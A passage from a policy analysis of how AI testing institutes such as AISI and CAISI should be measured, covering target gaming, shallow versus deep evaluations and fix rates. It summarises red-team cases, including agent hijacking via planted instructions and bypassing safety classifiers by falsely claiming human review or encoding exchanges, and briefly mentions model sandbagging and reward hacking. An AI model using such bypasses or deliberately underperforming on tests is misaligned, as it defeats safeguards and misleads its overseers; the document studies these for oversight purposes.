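The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, increased its inspections of water companies even faster, from 1,409 in 2023–24 to over 4,000 the next year and over 10,000 the year after. Part of the increase came from inspecting different kinds of sites. An official quoted in the agency's *4000 inspections and counting* (2025) said that inspectors had previously focused on the highest-risk sites, such as sewage treatment works. By March 2025, about 40% of the sites one team had inspected were pumping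 stations and sewer overflows. This usefully widened the agency's coverage, but it also means that the agency did not do seven times as much of the same work.

The agency's target also rose with its results. In *Water Companies*, a minister's answer to an MP, Hardy (2026) confirms that the agency completed over 4,000 inspections and then raised its target to 10,000. There is no sign that the agency held back, since it beat the higher target too, but targets that rise with results give managers a reason to do so, as they did in Soviet factories.

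The Environment Agency's *Inspections target smashed with 10,000 health checks on water network* also reported that inspectors had found companies breaking their permit conditions over 3,000 times, which is more useful to know than the total number of inspections. Hatcher (2026), in *Increase in water network inspections shows shocking scale of permit breaches*, welcomed the inspections on behalf of the Rivers Trust, an environmental charity, and asked regulators to make sure someone acted on the 3,000 problems.

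### Whether targets did more harm than good

In January 2009 the BMJ, a medical journal, ran a debate titled *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* Gubb (2009), who directed the health unit at the think tank Civitas, answered yes. Gubb argued that targets had worsened all of the hardest problems in health care: poor communication, weak leadership and services that don't work together. Gubb also argued that people will behave like "knaves and pawns" if managers treat them that way. Gubb preferred the approach of the carmaker Toyota, where staff study how the work flows and redesign it themselves, and cited an Australian hospital, Flinders Medical Centre, that had adopted it.

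Bevan (2009), who declared an interest as someone who had helped develop the star ratings, argued that Labour's targets were flawed but better than any alternative. Bevan relied mainly on comparisons with Scotland and Wales. England had the shortest waits and the fastest ambulances of the four nations, despite spending the least per person. Bevan accepted that gaming occurred but saw it as a sign that managers took the targets seriously, and called for audits and random checks rather than abolition.

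The Conservatives, then in opposition, wanted to replace waiting-time targets with measures of patients' health. Bevan replied that treating people sooner makes them healthier, and pointed out that Wales had longer waits and more deaths from causes that health care can prevent. This comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because death rates also depend on poverty and smoking. The emergency department study, published ten years later, is much better evidence that treating people sooner makes them healthier.

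Bevan compared the English regime with what England had before and what Wales had at the time, and it clearly did better on waiting times. Gubb compared it with a well-run service whose staff improve it because they want to. Such a service might well do better than the English regime, but nobody had shown how to produce one across a whole country, and Bevan and Hamblin cite evidence that telling hospitals privately how they are doing gives them little incentive to improve.

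A reported improvement can be partly real and partly the result of gaming. At the ambulance trusts, which reported improvements of up to 20%, the false part that analysts could measure was at most 6%. Even accurate figures leave out harm to anything outside the target. In Bristol, the figures for new appointments were no less accurate for omitting the patients who lost their sight. Reported figures are therefore not enough to judge the regime as a whole, which requires subtracting such harm from the real gains.

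### When a target is reported as met

Bevan and Hood concluded that when an organisation reports meeting a target, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four situations applies.

| Situation | An example from the NHS |
|---|---|
| The service is doing well, whether anyone measures the work or not | A hospital treats people sooner and nothing else suffers |
| The measured work is good, at the expense of work nobody measures | New eye patients get prompt appointments while existing patients lose their sight |
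| The figures are accurate, but staff have defeated the purpose of the target | Family doctors had to offer appointments within two working days, so some practices refused to book any further ahead |
| The organisation missed the target and concealed it | Ambulance staff change response times of over eight minutes |

An honest organisation in the first situation suffers from this too, because it cannot prove that it is not in the fourth.

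Gaming was likely partly because jobs and reputations depended on a few numbers. Lowering the stakes would have reduced the temptation, but judging by Wales, it would probably have reduced the improvement as well. Low stakes don't guarantee honest figures either. Scotland's published statistics left out large numbers of patients who were waiting for treatment.

The organisations also produced the data used to judge them. Hospitals kept their own waiting lists, police officers decided what to record as a crime, and ambulance trusts decided which emergencies were life-threatening. Vague definitions made this worse, because staff could improve a figure without recording anything plainly false.

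Finally, nobody systematically audited the data behind English hospitals' star ratings, although hospitals constantly complained about how many inspectors they had. Bevan and Hood called this gap the "audit hole". Spot checks, whistle-blowers and inspectors looking into other matters exposed most of the gaming described here. Ministers had little reason to look harder, because good hospital figures also made the government look good.

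## How a target for evaluations could change an institute's work

There is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has gamed its count of evaluations. Outsiders would struggle to spot gaming because neither institute publishes a full list of its tests, but staff also have little reason to do it. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) contains no target for the number of models AISI tests. Predictions of what would happen if ministers set one therefore rest on economic theory and on how hospitals, ambulance trusts and police forces responded to their own targets.

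### Rewarding the part that shows

Commercial clients commonly offer builders a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, but homeowners rarely do, even though builders are often late and the delays can be very disruptive. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) suggested that this is because commercial clients can write down quality standards and check them. Homeowners mostly can't, so a builder could earn a bonus for speed by rushing work the homeowner is unable to judge. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that the reason could instead be that homeowners keep changing the design, which makes any deadline meaningless.

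They turned the idea into a model of someone who does two kinds of work for an employer who can measure only one. In an AI testing institute, let c be the hours that staff spend on work that raises the count, and d the hours they spend making evaluations thorough. Staff get a fixed salary w, plus a reward a for each hour of counted work. The effort costs them C, which depends only on their total hours. They choose c and d to make this as large as possible:

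w + a × c − C(c + d)

With no reward, a is zero and staff gain nothing by favouring either kind of work. The model assumes that people are content to work up to some limit without extra pay, so they work that long and divide the hours as the director asks. Once a is above zero, each hour moved from thorough work to counted work earns them a and takes no extra effort, so they move hours until d is zero. If a test with no thorough work behind it is worthless, the public would have been better off paying a flat salary.

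This result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that staff can switch freely between the two kinds of work and find them equally tiring, that nobody can measure the thorough work at all, and that the reward rises in a straight line with the measured work. None of these assumptions quite fits an institute. An auditor could see how many hours went into a test, a quick test is rarely worthless, and a target usually brings a reward when it is met and nothing more for exceeding it.

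Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out a more general case, in which the two kinds of work compete for time but staff do some of each. If luck plays no part in the measured results, the best reward is

a = V − k × U

Here V is the value of one more unit of counted work, U is the value of one more unit of thorough work, and k is the amount of thorough work staff give up for each extra unit of counted work. If V is 1, U is 3 and k is 0.5, then a is −0.5, and any reward for counted work does more harm than good. If k is only 0.1, then a is 0.7 and a moderate reward makes sense. k can also be negative, because software staff wrote to test one model quickly might make a thorough study of the next one easier. So the harm from a target depends heavily on how much thorough work it would displace, and nobody appears to have measured that for AISI or CAISI.

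### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People often explain bad targets by citing Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks started setting targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart had helped study this relationship in Britain, and the first results suggested it was quite stable, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and those involving the measures the banks had chosen as targets had broken down the most.

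Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that this was a "throwaway line" based on limited observation. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart’s Law* that Strathern was writing about examinations.

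In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued for what is now known as Campbell's law: the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was police forces judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and some burglars probably confessed to crimes they had not committed. These confessions improved the police's figures, but they also meant that courts gave lighter sentences to burglars who admitted to more crimes.

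Suppose an institute has tended to find more flaws in years when it tested more models, and a minister therefore orders more tests. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect that relationship to break down, and Campbell's law is a reason to expect pressure on staff to inflate the number and to lose sight of what the tests are for. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed how the institute could find fewer flaws even if every figure is accurate and nobody cheats. Their model is more useful to a minister than either law because it gives conditions under which a target would do no harm.

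### Twelve deep evaluations or sixty shallow ones

Suppose an institute has 12,000 staff hours a year for testing. It can do 12 deep evaluations of 1,000 hours, each with a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw, or 60 shallow ones of 200 hours, each with a much lower chance. All the figures are invented.

| Plan | Evaluations | Chance that each finds a serious flaw | Expected findings |
|---|---|---|---|
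| Deep | 12 | 60% | 7.2 |
| Shallow, weak tests | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Shallow, better tests | 60 | 12% | 7.2 |
| Shallow, very good tests | 60 | 20% | 12 |

With the weak tests, the institute would report five times as many evaluations and find less than half as many flaws. Legislators could easily mistake the drop for good news. The chance that all 60 weak tests find nothing is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, compared with about one in 60,000 for the 12 deep evaluations. In a year when the weak tests found nothing, the institute could truthfully report a record number of evaluations and no serious flaws.

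A target might lead the institute to replace only some of its deep evaluations. If the minister demanded 36 evaluations, staff could give up six of the deep ones and use the time for 30 of the weak shallow ones. The institute's count would triple, but its expected findings would fall by more than a quarter, from 7.2 to 5.1.

The conclusion reverses when a shallow test has more than a 12% chance of finding a flaw. A shallow evaluation takes a fifth of the time, so it needs only a fifth of the success rate to use staff time equally well. At 20%, the institute should switch to shallow tests even if it has no target for the number of evaluations. An institute would have to try both methods on the same models to learn which row of the table applies to it.

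The calculation treats all flaws as different and equally serious. Sixty quick tests with the same tools might find the same flaw repeatedly, and a flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find might be worse than one that takes 200. On the other hand, if testers find a flaw quickly, criminals could too.

### Raising the count without finding more

The example also assumes there are 60 models worth testing. AISI took about two years to test just over 30. To reach 60 in one year, staff would probably have to change what they tested or how they counted.

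Splitting tests would be the easiest way for an institute that counts evaluations, as CAISI does, to meet a target. It could turn 12 evaluations into 48 without any extra work by counting the four risk areas in each one separately.

An institute that counts the models it tests could raise its count by retesting minor versions of the same models. Staff would already have access and working tests, so a retest would take much less time than testing a new model. Some retests are worth doing because a new version can be more capable, as with Claude Mythos Preview. Counting each model only once would discourage these retests, but counting every version would encourage staff to test trivial updates.

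Staff could also choose open-weight models, which they can download without weeks of negotiation. Testing these is worthwhile, since the AI Security Institute found that the leading ones were catching up with closed models on cyber tasks. But if each model adds one to the total, a director who is behind on the target would get closer to it by testing three obscure open models than by spending a month seeking access to the most capable closed one.

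Automated tests offer another shortcut, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Staff under pressure would be tempted to keep running the tests they had already automated. Those tests might get weaker with use, because a good score is less informative if developers have trained their models to do well on a familiar set of questions. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems themselves, treating the system as the worker who favours whatever its designers measure.

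The most damaging response to a target would be to avoid findings that might lead companies to withdraw the institute's access. Companies control the terms on which outsiders evaluate their models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to embed in their laboratories. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a related danger, "evaluator capture", in which an evaluator paid by the companies it evaluates becomes less useful to everyone else. It compares such evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated.

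AISI gets its money from taxpayers, so it has less to lose by annoying a company. A target for the number of models tested would give it a new reason to avoid doing so, because each company that withdrew would make the target harder to reach. CAISI has a similar weakness because its testing also depends on agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been updated since 2024.

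So far there is no sign that AISI has softened its findings to protect its access. It has continued to publish unflattering findings about leading companies' models, including GPT-6 Astra. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI also does not look like a punishment for anything AISI had published. Kelly quoted a senior US official as saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

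### A pause for safety

A count can also fall because an institute has behaved responsibly. After the incident in its cyber tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest evaluations and reported that several of its teams had worked on improving security, which does not add to the number of models evaluated.

The invented institute completes one deep evaluation a month, so a two-month pause would cut the year's total from 12 to 10. If the minister had set a target of 12, the director could still reach it by doing nine deep evaluations and three shallow ones in the ten months left. The director could also decide that the incident was not serious enough to justify a pause. That would be the worst outcome, because a badly contained test endangers members of the public who know nothing about it.

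Ministers could exempt safety pauses from the target, but someone would then have to decide which pauses qualified. They would have some discretion, much as ambulance trusts did in deciding which calls were life-threatening.

Finding a serious flaw also slows the count, because staff have to confirm the flaw, explain it to the developer and test the repair instead of evaluating the next model. An institute would therefore meet a target more easily if its tests found no serious flaws.

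### Why a target might do less harm

AISI's researchers may refuse to work this way. According to AISI, they have experience at leading industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, and many presumably joined because they care about the risks. They already do valuable work that the count leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites cases in which AISI and CAISI found safety problems before a model's release and the developer then dealt with them.

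To add motives like these to the model, suppose a researcher would give up v in pay to spend an hour on thorough work instead of counted work. A reward smaller than v for an hour of counted work changes nothing, and a larger one makes the researcher switch. Professional pride therefore protects against a weak target, but less against a strong one. Researchers also don't choose all their own projects. A director who has to explain a missed target to a minister may assign them to quick tests regardless of their preferences. Doctors and ambulance staff had professional motives too, and some of their organisations still gamed their targets.

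The rewards attached to AISI's count of evaluations are weak at present, since no published rule links it to anyone's pay or budget. Few ambulance trusts met their eight-minute target until it counted towards their star ratings, which suggests that AISI's staff are unlikely to distort their work for a figure in an annual report.

A number can have consequences even if no one announces a target. If MPs asked every year why the total had not risen faster, or the Treasury used it to set AISI's next budget, directors would learn to treat the total as a target. Bevan and Hood included praise and shame, along with bonuses and budgets, among the rewards and penalties that drive target systems.

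Automation could make the dispute less important by making broad testing cheap. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They used item response theory, a statistical method for estimating what each question in a test reveals about whoever answers it. For several of the benchmarks, they found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the earlier answers, could replace the full set. This cut the cost of an evaluation by 97% to 99%, so an institute could run between 33 and 100 times as many for the same money. The method could also detect simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

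Savings on that scale would change the earlier calculation. If a shallow evaluation took 20 staff hours instead of 200, it would need only a 1.2% chance of finding a serious flaw to match a deep one. But the differences between models in this study came mostly from how strictly they refused requests, how truthful they were and how they handled harm in context. Ten questions about those things would not show whether a model could break into a computer network over several hours.

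*Performance Manipulation* (2026) models machine learning competitions in which AI has made mechanical work easy. Contestants put too much effort into that work because it raises their visible scores, although the organiser wants creative work. If AI saves an institute time, a target for evaluations could similarly lead it to run more quick tests. Without a target, it would be freer to use that time for in-depth ones.

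### When shallow tests are right

An institute may have good reasons to run many shallow tests, even if they rarely prove anything alone. Suppose 50 new models come out in a year and ten have a serious flaw, which a deep evaluation would find nine times out of ten. With 12,000 hours, the institute could deeply evaluate 12 models chosen at random. On average, 2.4 of them would have a flaw, and staff would find about 2.2.

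The institute could instead spend 20 hours screening each of the 50 models, which would take 1,000 hours. If the screen flagged seven of the ten flawed models and four harmless ones, staff would have exactly enough time left for deep evaluations of all 11. They would expect to find 6.3 flaws, nearly three times as many as before. Doctors similarly use cheap tests to decide which patients need a scan.

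This only works if staff follow up on the models they flag. An institute that screened all 50 and then stopped would report the same number of models tested as one that also did the 11 deep evaluations. The screen also has to be reasonably good at detecting danger. Three flawed models got through this one, and AISI has shown that tests with low compute limits can miss abilities that appear when a model has longer to work.

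Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests how an institute could set a target for screening without undermining its deep evaluations. They found that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and offer stronger rewards only in the first. An institute could set a target for a screening team and none for the people who investigate what it flags. The screeners would still have a reason to rush, so someone would need to retest a sample of the models they had passed.

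## Measuring what an institute's findings change

Better screening would help an institute find more flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In March 2026, Narayan told an MP about a "large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. The MP had instead asked how AISI learns of incidents involving AI in critical national infrastructure.

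If developers addressed 95 vulnerabilities, the answer would be true whether AISI had found 100 or 1,000. "Addressed" is also vague, since a developer can address a flaw by blocking one version of an attack. The UK government was no more precise in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its press release about the trends report. It claimed "a key role" for the UK in fixing vulnerabilities before AI systems come into wide use.

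Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, and they link to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. The figure does not appear in that document's performance report, where DSIT describes AISI's achievements. It probably comes from Beaumont's review of 2025, where "dozens" referred only to work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri seem to have applied it to all three years of AISI's testing.

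Beaumont's heading was "We uncovered and helped fix critical vulnerabilities", but Beaumont didn't say how many were critical or how many had been fixed. The same paragraph reports another 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with the security company Gray Swan in which people attacked AI agents. That total presumably counts every successful attack separately. An institute that could report either "dozens" or 62,000 has to define what it counts as one vulnerability. It could sensibly count attacks as one vulnerability if a single repair would stop them all.

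### What the companies say they fixed

The most detailed public evidence about fixes comes from the companies. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found in their products.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's staff thought at first that the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other defences blocked their use. The staff then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business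 day.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but seems to have found these flaws after the product's release. An institute that reported only fixes made before release would get no credit for finding these flaws.

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May to August 2025, its staff attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content. OpenAI did not say how many reports led to each kind of change or whether every report led to a fix.

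AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers could still develop universal attacks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many automatic warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. The testers also had advantages that criminals lack. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the flaws they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover.

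Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five kinds of weakness in its classifiers, which the two institutes tested before and after deployment, but gives no totals or repair times. In one case, testers got past a classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. In another, they encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. The testers had also recently built a system that improves weak jailbreaks automatically, and Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its defences.

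Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) cited these posts as evidence of "concrete security improvements". AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also referred readers to the companies for details. So the public evidence that these institutes are effective comes largely from the companies they test, which have reasons to flatter governments and look responsible. But the specific cases are more convincing than the general praise, because OpenAI had little reason to invent a flaw that could have let strangers take over its customers' accounts.

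### From discovery to a lasting repair

A committee could get a much clearer picture if the institute kept a record of each finding and reported a few figures from it.

| Stage | Measure |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Number of distinct findings |
| Grading | Number graded serious before the developer responds |
| Report | Median days from discovery to telling the developer |
| Fix | Share of serious findings fixed before release; median days from report to fix |
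| Retest | Share of fixes that the institute has attacked again without success |
| Later versions | Share of confirmed fixes that stop working in a later version |

Flaws in AI safeguards are hard to grade because no scale for them is as well established as the 0-to-10 scale that software engineers use for security flaws. In September 2025 AISI published a post, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, on how far established methods for disclosing software flaws could be adapted to AI safeguards. An institute could grade a jailbreak by how many kinds of harmful request it unlocks, how useful the model's answers are, and how much skill the attack takes.

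An institute sometimes has to change a finding's grade. CAISI, for example, would have had to do so when it realised that two apparently useless flaws were dangerous in combination. The institute should record the date and reason for each change, because otherwise it could improve its fix rate by downgrading findings that the developer had refused to fix.

The share fixed before release also depends on how much warning the developer had. A company that learns of a flaw the night before a launch can't fairly be expected to repair it in time, although it could postpone the launch. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that AISI's work helps companies make deployment decisions, which might include delaying a model or restricting who can use it. These measures matter, but they don't fix the flaw, so the institute should count them separately from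 fixes.

Repair times are easy to misreport, because leaving out flaws that are still open can make a developer look faster when it has fixed fewer of them. Suppose a developer fixes three serious flaws after one, three and five days, and two others are still open after 90 days. The median is three days for the fixed flaws but five days for all five. If the developer had also failed to fix the flaw that took five days, the median for the fixed flaws would have fallen to two days, while the median for all five would have risen to over 90.

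Published cases also make it look as if flaws get fixed more often than they do. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports on flaws that the company Alt Security found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of the dozens more it had disclosed privately still had none. Counting only the published flaws would give a fix rate of 100%. There is good reason not to publish unfixed flaws, since doing so helps attackers, but it means that MPs can't use the success stories from OpenAI and Anthropic to judge how often developers fix what AISI finds.

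### Checking that a fix works

Developers can change a safeguard without anyone outside the company confirming that the change worked. AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 before its launch in April 2026. In six hours of expert work, its testers developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, according to the model's system card, the testing report released with it. AISI could not verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem.

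An institute could probably have included this fix in a count of all fixes, but not in a count of confirmed ones. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and verified, which suggests that its updates were useful. But this left open whether AISI could have broken the safeguards again in another six hours.

The number of fixes reported can depend heavily on how much confirmation is required to count a flaw as fixed. DIGIT reports that people had marked more than 70,000 findings from Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding flaws in software, as fixed, while an automatic process had judged more than 500,000 to be resolved. A company could truthfully present either figure as its record, although the second is about seven times the first.

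An institute should try variations on an attack before it confirms a fix, because a partial repair may stop only the original attack. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading AI models to repair six complex software flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely. They often closed some routes to it and left others open, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Repairing software is different from strengthening an AI model's safeguards, but the same precaution should apply.

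Variations also matter when the next model comes out. The security company Penligent, citing the GPT-5.6 system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, although OpenAI called the model's safeguards its "most robust yet". OpenAI mitigated the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones. The rate at which attacks "returned" in GPT-5.6 could therefore be zero if only identical attacks count, but high if close variants count too. The institute would have to choose a definition before testing and keep to it.

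Open-weight models need a separate fix rate. As the AI Security Institute points out, a developer can't patch a jailbreak in a model that other people are running on their own computers. It can only improve the next model. If an institute combined open-weight and closed models in one fix rate, its staff could raise the rate by neglecting open-weight models.

### Forty findings or twelve

Two invented institutes show how much the choice of measure matters.

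| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 40 | 12 |
| Serious findings | 10 | 9 |
| Serious findings fixed | 4 | 8 |
| Share of serious findings fixed | 40% | 89% |
| Serious findings still open | 6 | 1 |

Institute B led developers to fix twice as many serious flaws as Institute A did, but a minister who reported only the number of findings would make A look more than three times as productive.

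An overall fix rate could make A look better again. Suppose developers also fixed 28 of A's 30 minor findings and none of B's three. They would have fixed 32 of A's 40 findings, or 80%, and eight of B's 12, or 67%. A's rate is higher only because A found so many minor flaws, which are often easy to repair. The measure should therefore cover only serious findings.

B's figures may be misleading too. B graded 75% of its findings as serious, compared with A's 25%. B may be better at finding dangerous flaws, or it may use a looser standard for what counts as serious. If outside experts regraded both lists and judged only four of B's findings to be serious, and three of those had been fixed, B would have produced fewer serious fixes than A. A committee could have people regrade a sample of findings from each institute without telling them which institute each finding came from.

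The fixes also have to last. Suppose B retests its eight fixes and finds that six hold, but two of those six fail in the developer's next model. Four of the original nine serious flaws would still be fixed, or 44%. B could truthfully report 89% in the spring and 44% in the autumn, and the second figure is a better measure of how safe the public is.

Even then, A may not have done worse work, because it may have dealt with less cooperative companies. A low fix rate is a good reason to question both the institute and the developer. The institute should show that it reported each flaw promptly, and clearly enough for someone to reproduce it. Once it has shown this, the developer has to explain why any remaining flaws are still there.

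### When every model has a flaw

An institute could also report the share of models in which it found a flaw. For the AI Security Institute, that share would be 100%, since it disclosed in its trends report that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The figure would therefore not distinguish a model that resists attack for hours from one that gives way almost immediately.

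AISI therefore also measured how much effort each attack took. It compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI rounded the difference in time to 40-fold.

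This result is more useful than a count of flaws. Most determined people can spare ten minutes, but far fewer have both seven hours and an expert's skill, and AISI expected a novice to need much longer. A longer attack also gives the company more chances to notice it. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the best models can delay misuse, even if they can't prevent it for ever, and so give others time to prepare.

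The ratio comes from only two systems, though, and AISI did not name them or say whether the same company made both. It covers biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else. In this comparison, AISI measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, not whether their answers were accurate or a novice could use them. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent models. AISI acknowledged that progress could look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse it measured.

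An institute that wanted to impress a committee could therefore pick a weak old model and a strong new one. To prevent this, it would have to decide in advance which models and risks to compare. It should also use several testers, since a single tester may think of the right attack early by luck.

Testers' tools also change. A model that once took an expert seven hours to break might take much less time with AISI's automated technique of February 2026. The institute could correct for this by attacking the old model again with the new tools. If the old model now took five minutes to break and the new one took 50, the new safeguards would take ten times as long to break. Comparing the new model's 50 minutes with the old model's original ten would show only a fivefold improvement.

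It is also unclear how much of the 40-fold difference is due to AISI. Safeguards do not seem to improve just because models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The difference therefore probably came from deliberate work, and AISI attributed most of it to the companies. They had trained models to refuse more reliably, added systems to monitor conversations, and put more effort into finding and repairing universal jailbreaks. AISI helped with the work on jailbreaks, but so did the companies' own staff and other outside testers.

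### What audit offices claim to have changed

Public auditors also can't order a department to follow their advice, but they have long reported what happened after they gave it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in November 2026 that its work that fiscal year had produced $62.5 billion in financial benefits and 1,296 improvements to government operations. It had also published 663 products and made 1,173 new recommendations.

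The first two figures come closer to measuring outcomes than anything ministers have told MPs about AISI. Some of the improvements are specific enough to check. For example, GAO reports that the Defense Department acted on its recommendations to help at-risk service members return to civilian life.

Dividing the improvements by the new recommendations would give an impossible success rate of 110%, because agencies often take years to act and many of the improvements came from older recommendations. GAO has traditionally dealt with this by reporting the share of its recommendations from four years earlier that agencies have since implemented. Four years would be far too long for AISI, because developers replace their models within months. But AISI could report what had happened by December to each serious finding from January to March.

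The UK National Audit Office estimates the financial impact of its work, and has traditionally agreed the figures with the bodies it audits. Its public tracker of recommendations relies largely on departments' own accounts of their progress. Asking the audited body to confirm a saving is a useful check, since a department that disliked the auditor's report has little reason to overstate the saving. The same check would work less well for AISI, because a developer would have an incentive to confirm that it had fixed every problem.

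Auditors can game these measures by making easy recommendations. Suppose an audit office makes ten demanding recommendations and departments implement four of them, or 40%. The next year it gets the same result on ten equally demanding recommendations, but adds 40 easy ones, such as updating a guidance document, and departments implement 38 of those. Its success rate is now 84%, although it has achieved hardly anything more. An auditor could raise the rate further by recommending things that a department had already decided to do.

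An AI testing institute could raise its fix rate by asking a developer to block one particular wording of an attack, which might take an afternoon. Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards to stop a whole class of attacks must have taken far longer, but it would also count as one fix. A target for the fix rate would therefore give the institute's staff a reason to suggest quick fixes rather than redesigns. GAO reduces this problem by publishing the recommendations that agencies have not implemented and highlighting the most important. An AI testing institute couldn't safely publish descriptions of unfixed flaws, but it could publish how many serious ones were open and how long the oldest had been waiting.

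Financial totals have a different weakness, because a few large items can dominate them. Four savings make up 58% of GAO's $62.5 billion. One of these, worth $10.1 billion, came when Congress cut how much the Energy Department could lend, based on how much the department was likely to use. GAO's share of the credit depends on whether Congress would have made the cut anyway. If the department was never going to lend the money, taxpayers may also have saved less than $10.1 billion. AISI would find it even harder to produce such a total, since somebody would have to estimate the cost of attacks that never happened.

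### Who deserves the credit

Attribution means working out how much of a change the institute caused and how much would have happened without it. If AISI reports a flaw and OpenAI fixes it the next day, AISI clearly contributed, but OpenAI's own staff might have found the same flaw that week. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and OpenAI used several outside partners besides AISI.

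The easiest way to test whether a developer already knew about the flaws an institute reports is to use a sealed list. Before the institute reports its findings, the developer gives an independent person a dated list of the flaws it knows about. If the institute then reports 12 flaws and five are on the list, it can claim to have discovered at most seven. It may still deserve some credit for the other five, because a developer might repair a known flaw sooner once a government has found it too. The institute may have brought forward the repair of the seven by only a few weeks, but those weeks matter if they fall just after a release.

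A sealed list can't show whether testing made the finished product safer. To estimate that, an institute would need to compare safeguards it had tested with similar ones it had not. Suppose a company is preparing safeguards against six kinds of misuse, and the institute has time to test only three before release. It could choose the three at random. A separate team would then attack all six with the same tools and time limit. If the tested safeguards lasted nine hours on average and the others five, the best estimate would be that the institute's testing added four hours.

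One such trial would prove little. There are 20 ways to choose three safeguards out of six, so even if testing had no effect, the chosen three would turn out to be the three strongest one time in 20. The institute would need to repeat the trial with many models. The trial might also understate the effect of testing, because a sensible company would apply what it learned from the tested safeguards to the others. The institute should not leave testing for the most dangerous kind of misuse to chance, but it could always test for that kind and draw lots only among risks it considered about equally serious.

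The interruption to AISI's access in autumn 2026 allows a rougher comparison without drawing lots. AISI could test the models that companies released without its help, and compare the number of serious flaws with the number it usually finds in models it tested before release. If the models it hadn't tested before release had many more, that would be some evidence that its early testing works. The comparison would involve very few models, though, and US agencies may have found and reported some of the flaws that AISI would otherwise have caught.

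Shared fixes, like joint tests, can be counted twice. AISI and CAISI could not easily separate their contributions to Anthropic's improvements, but each could name the other whenever it reports a shared fix.

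## Measuring whether an institute's judgements are right

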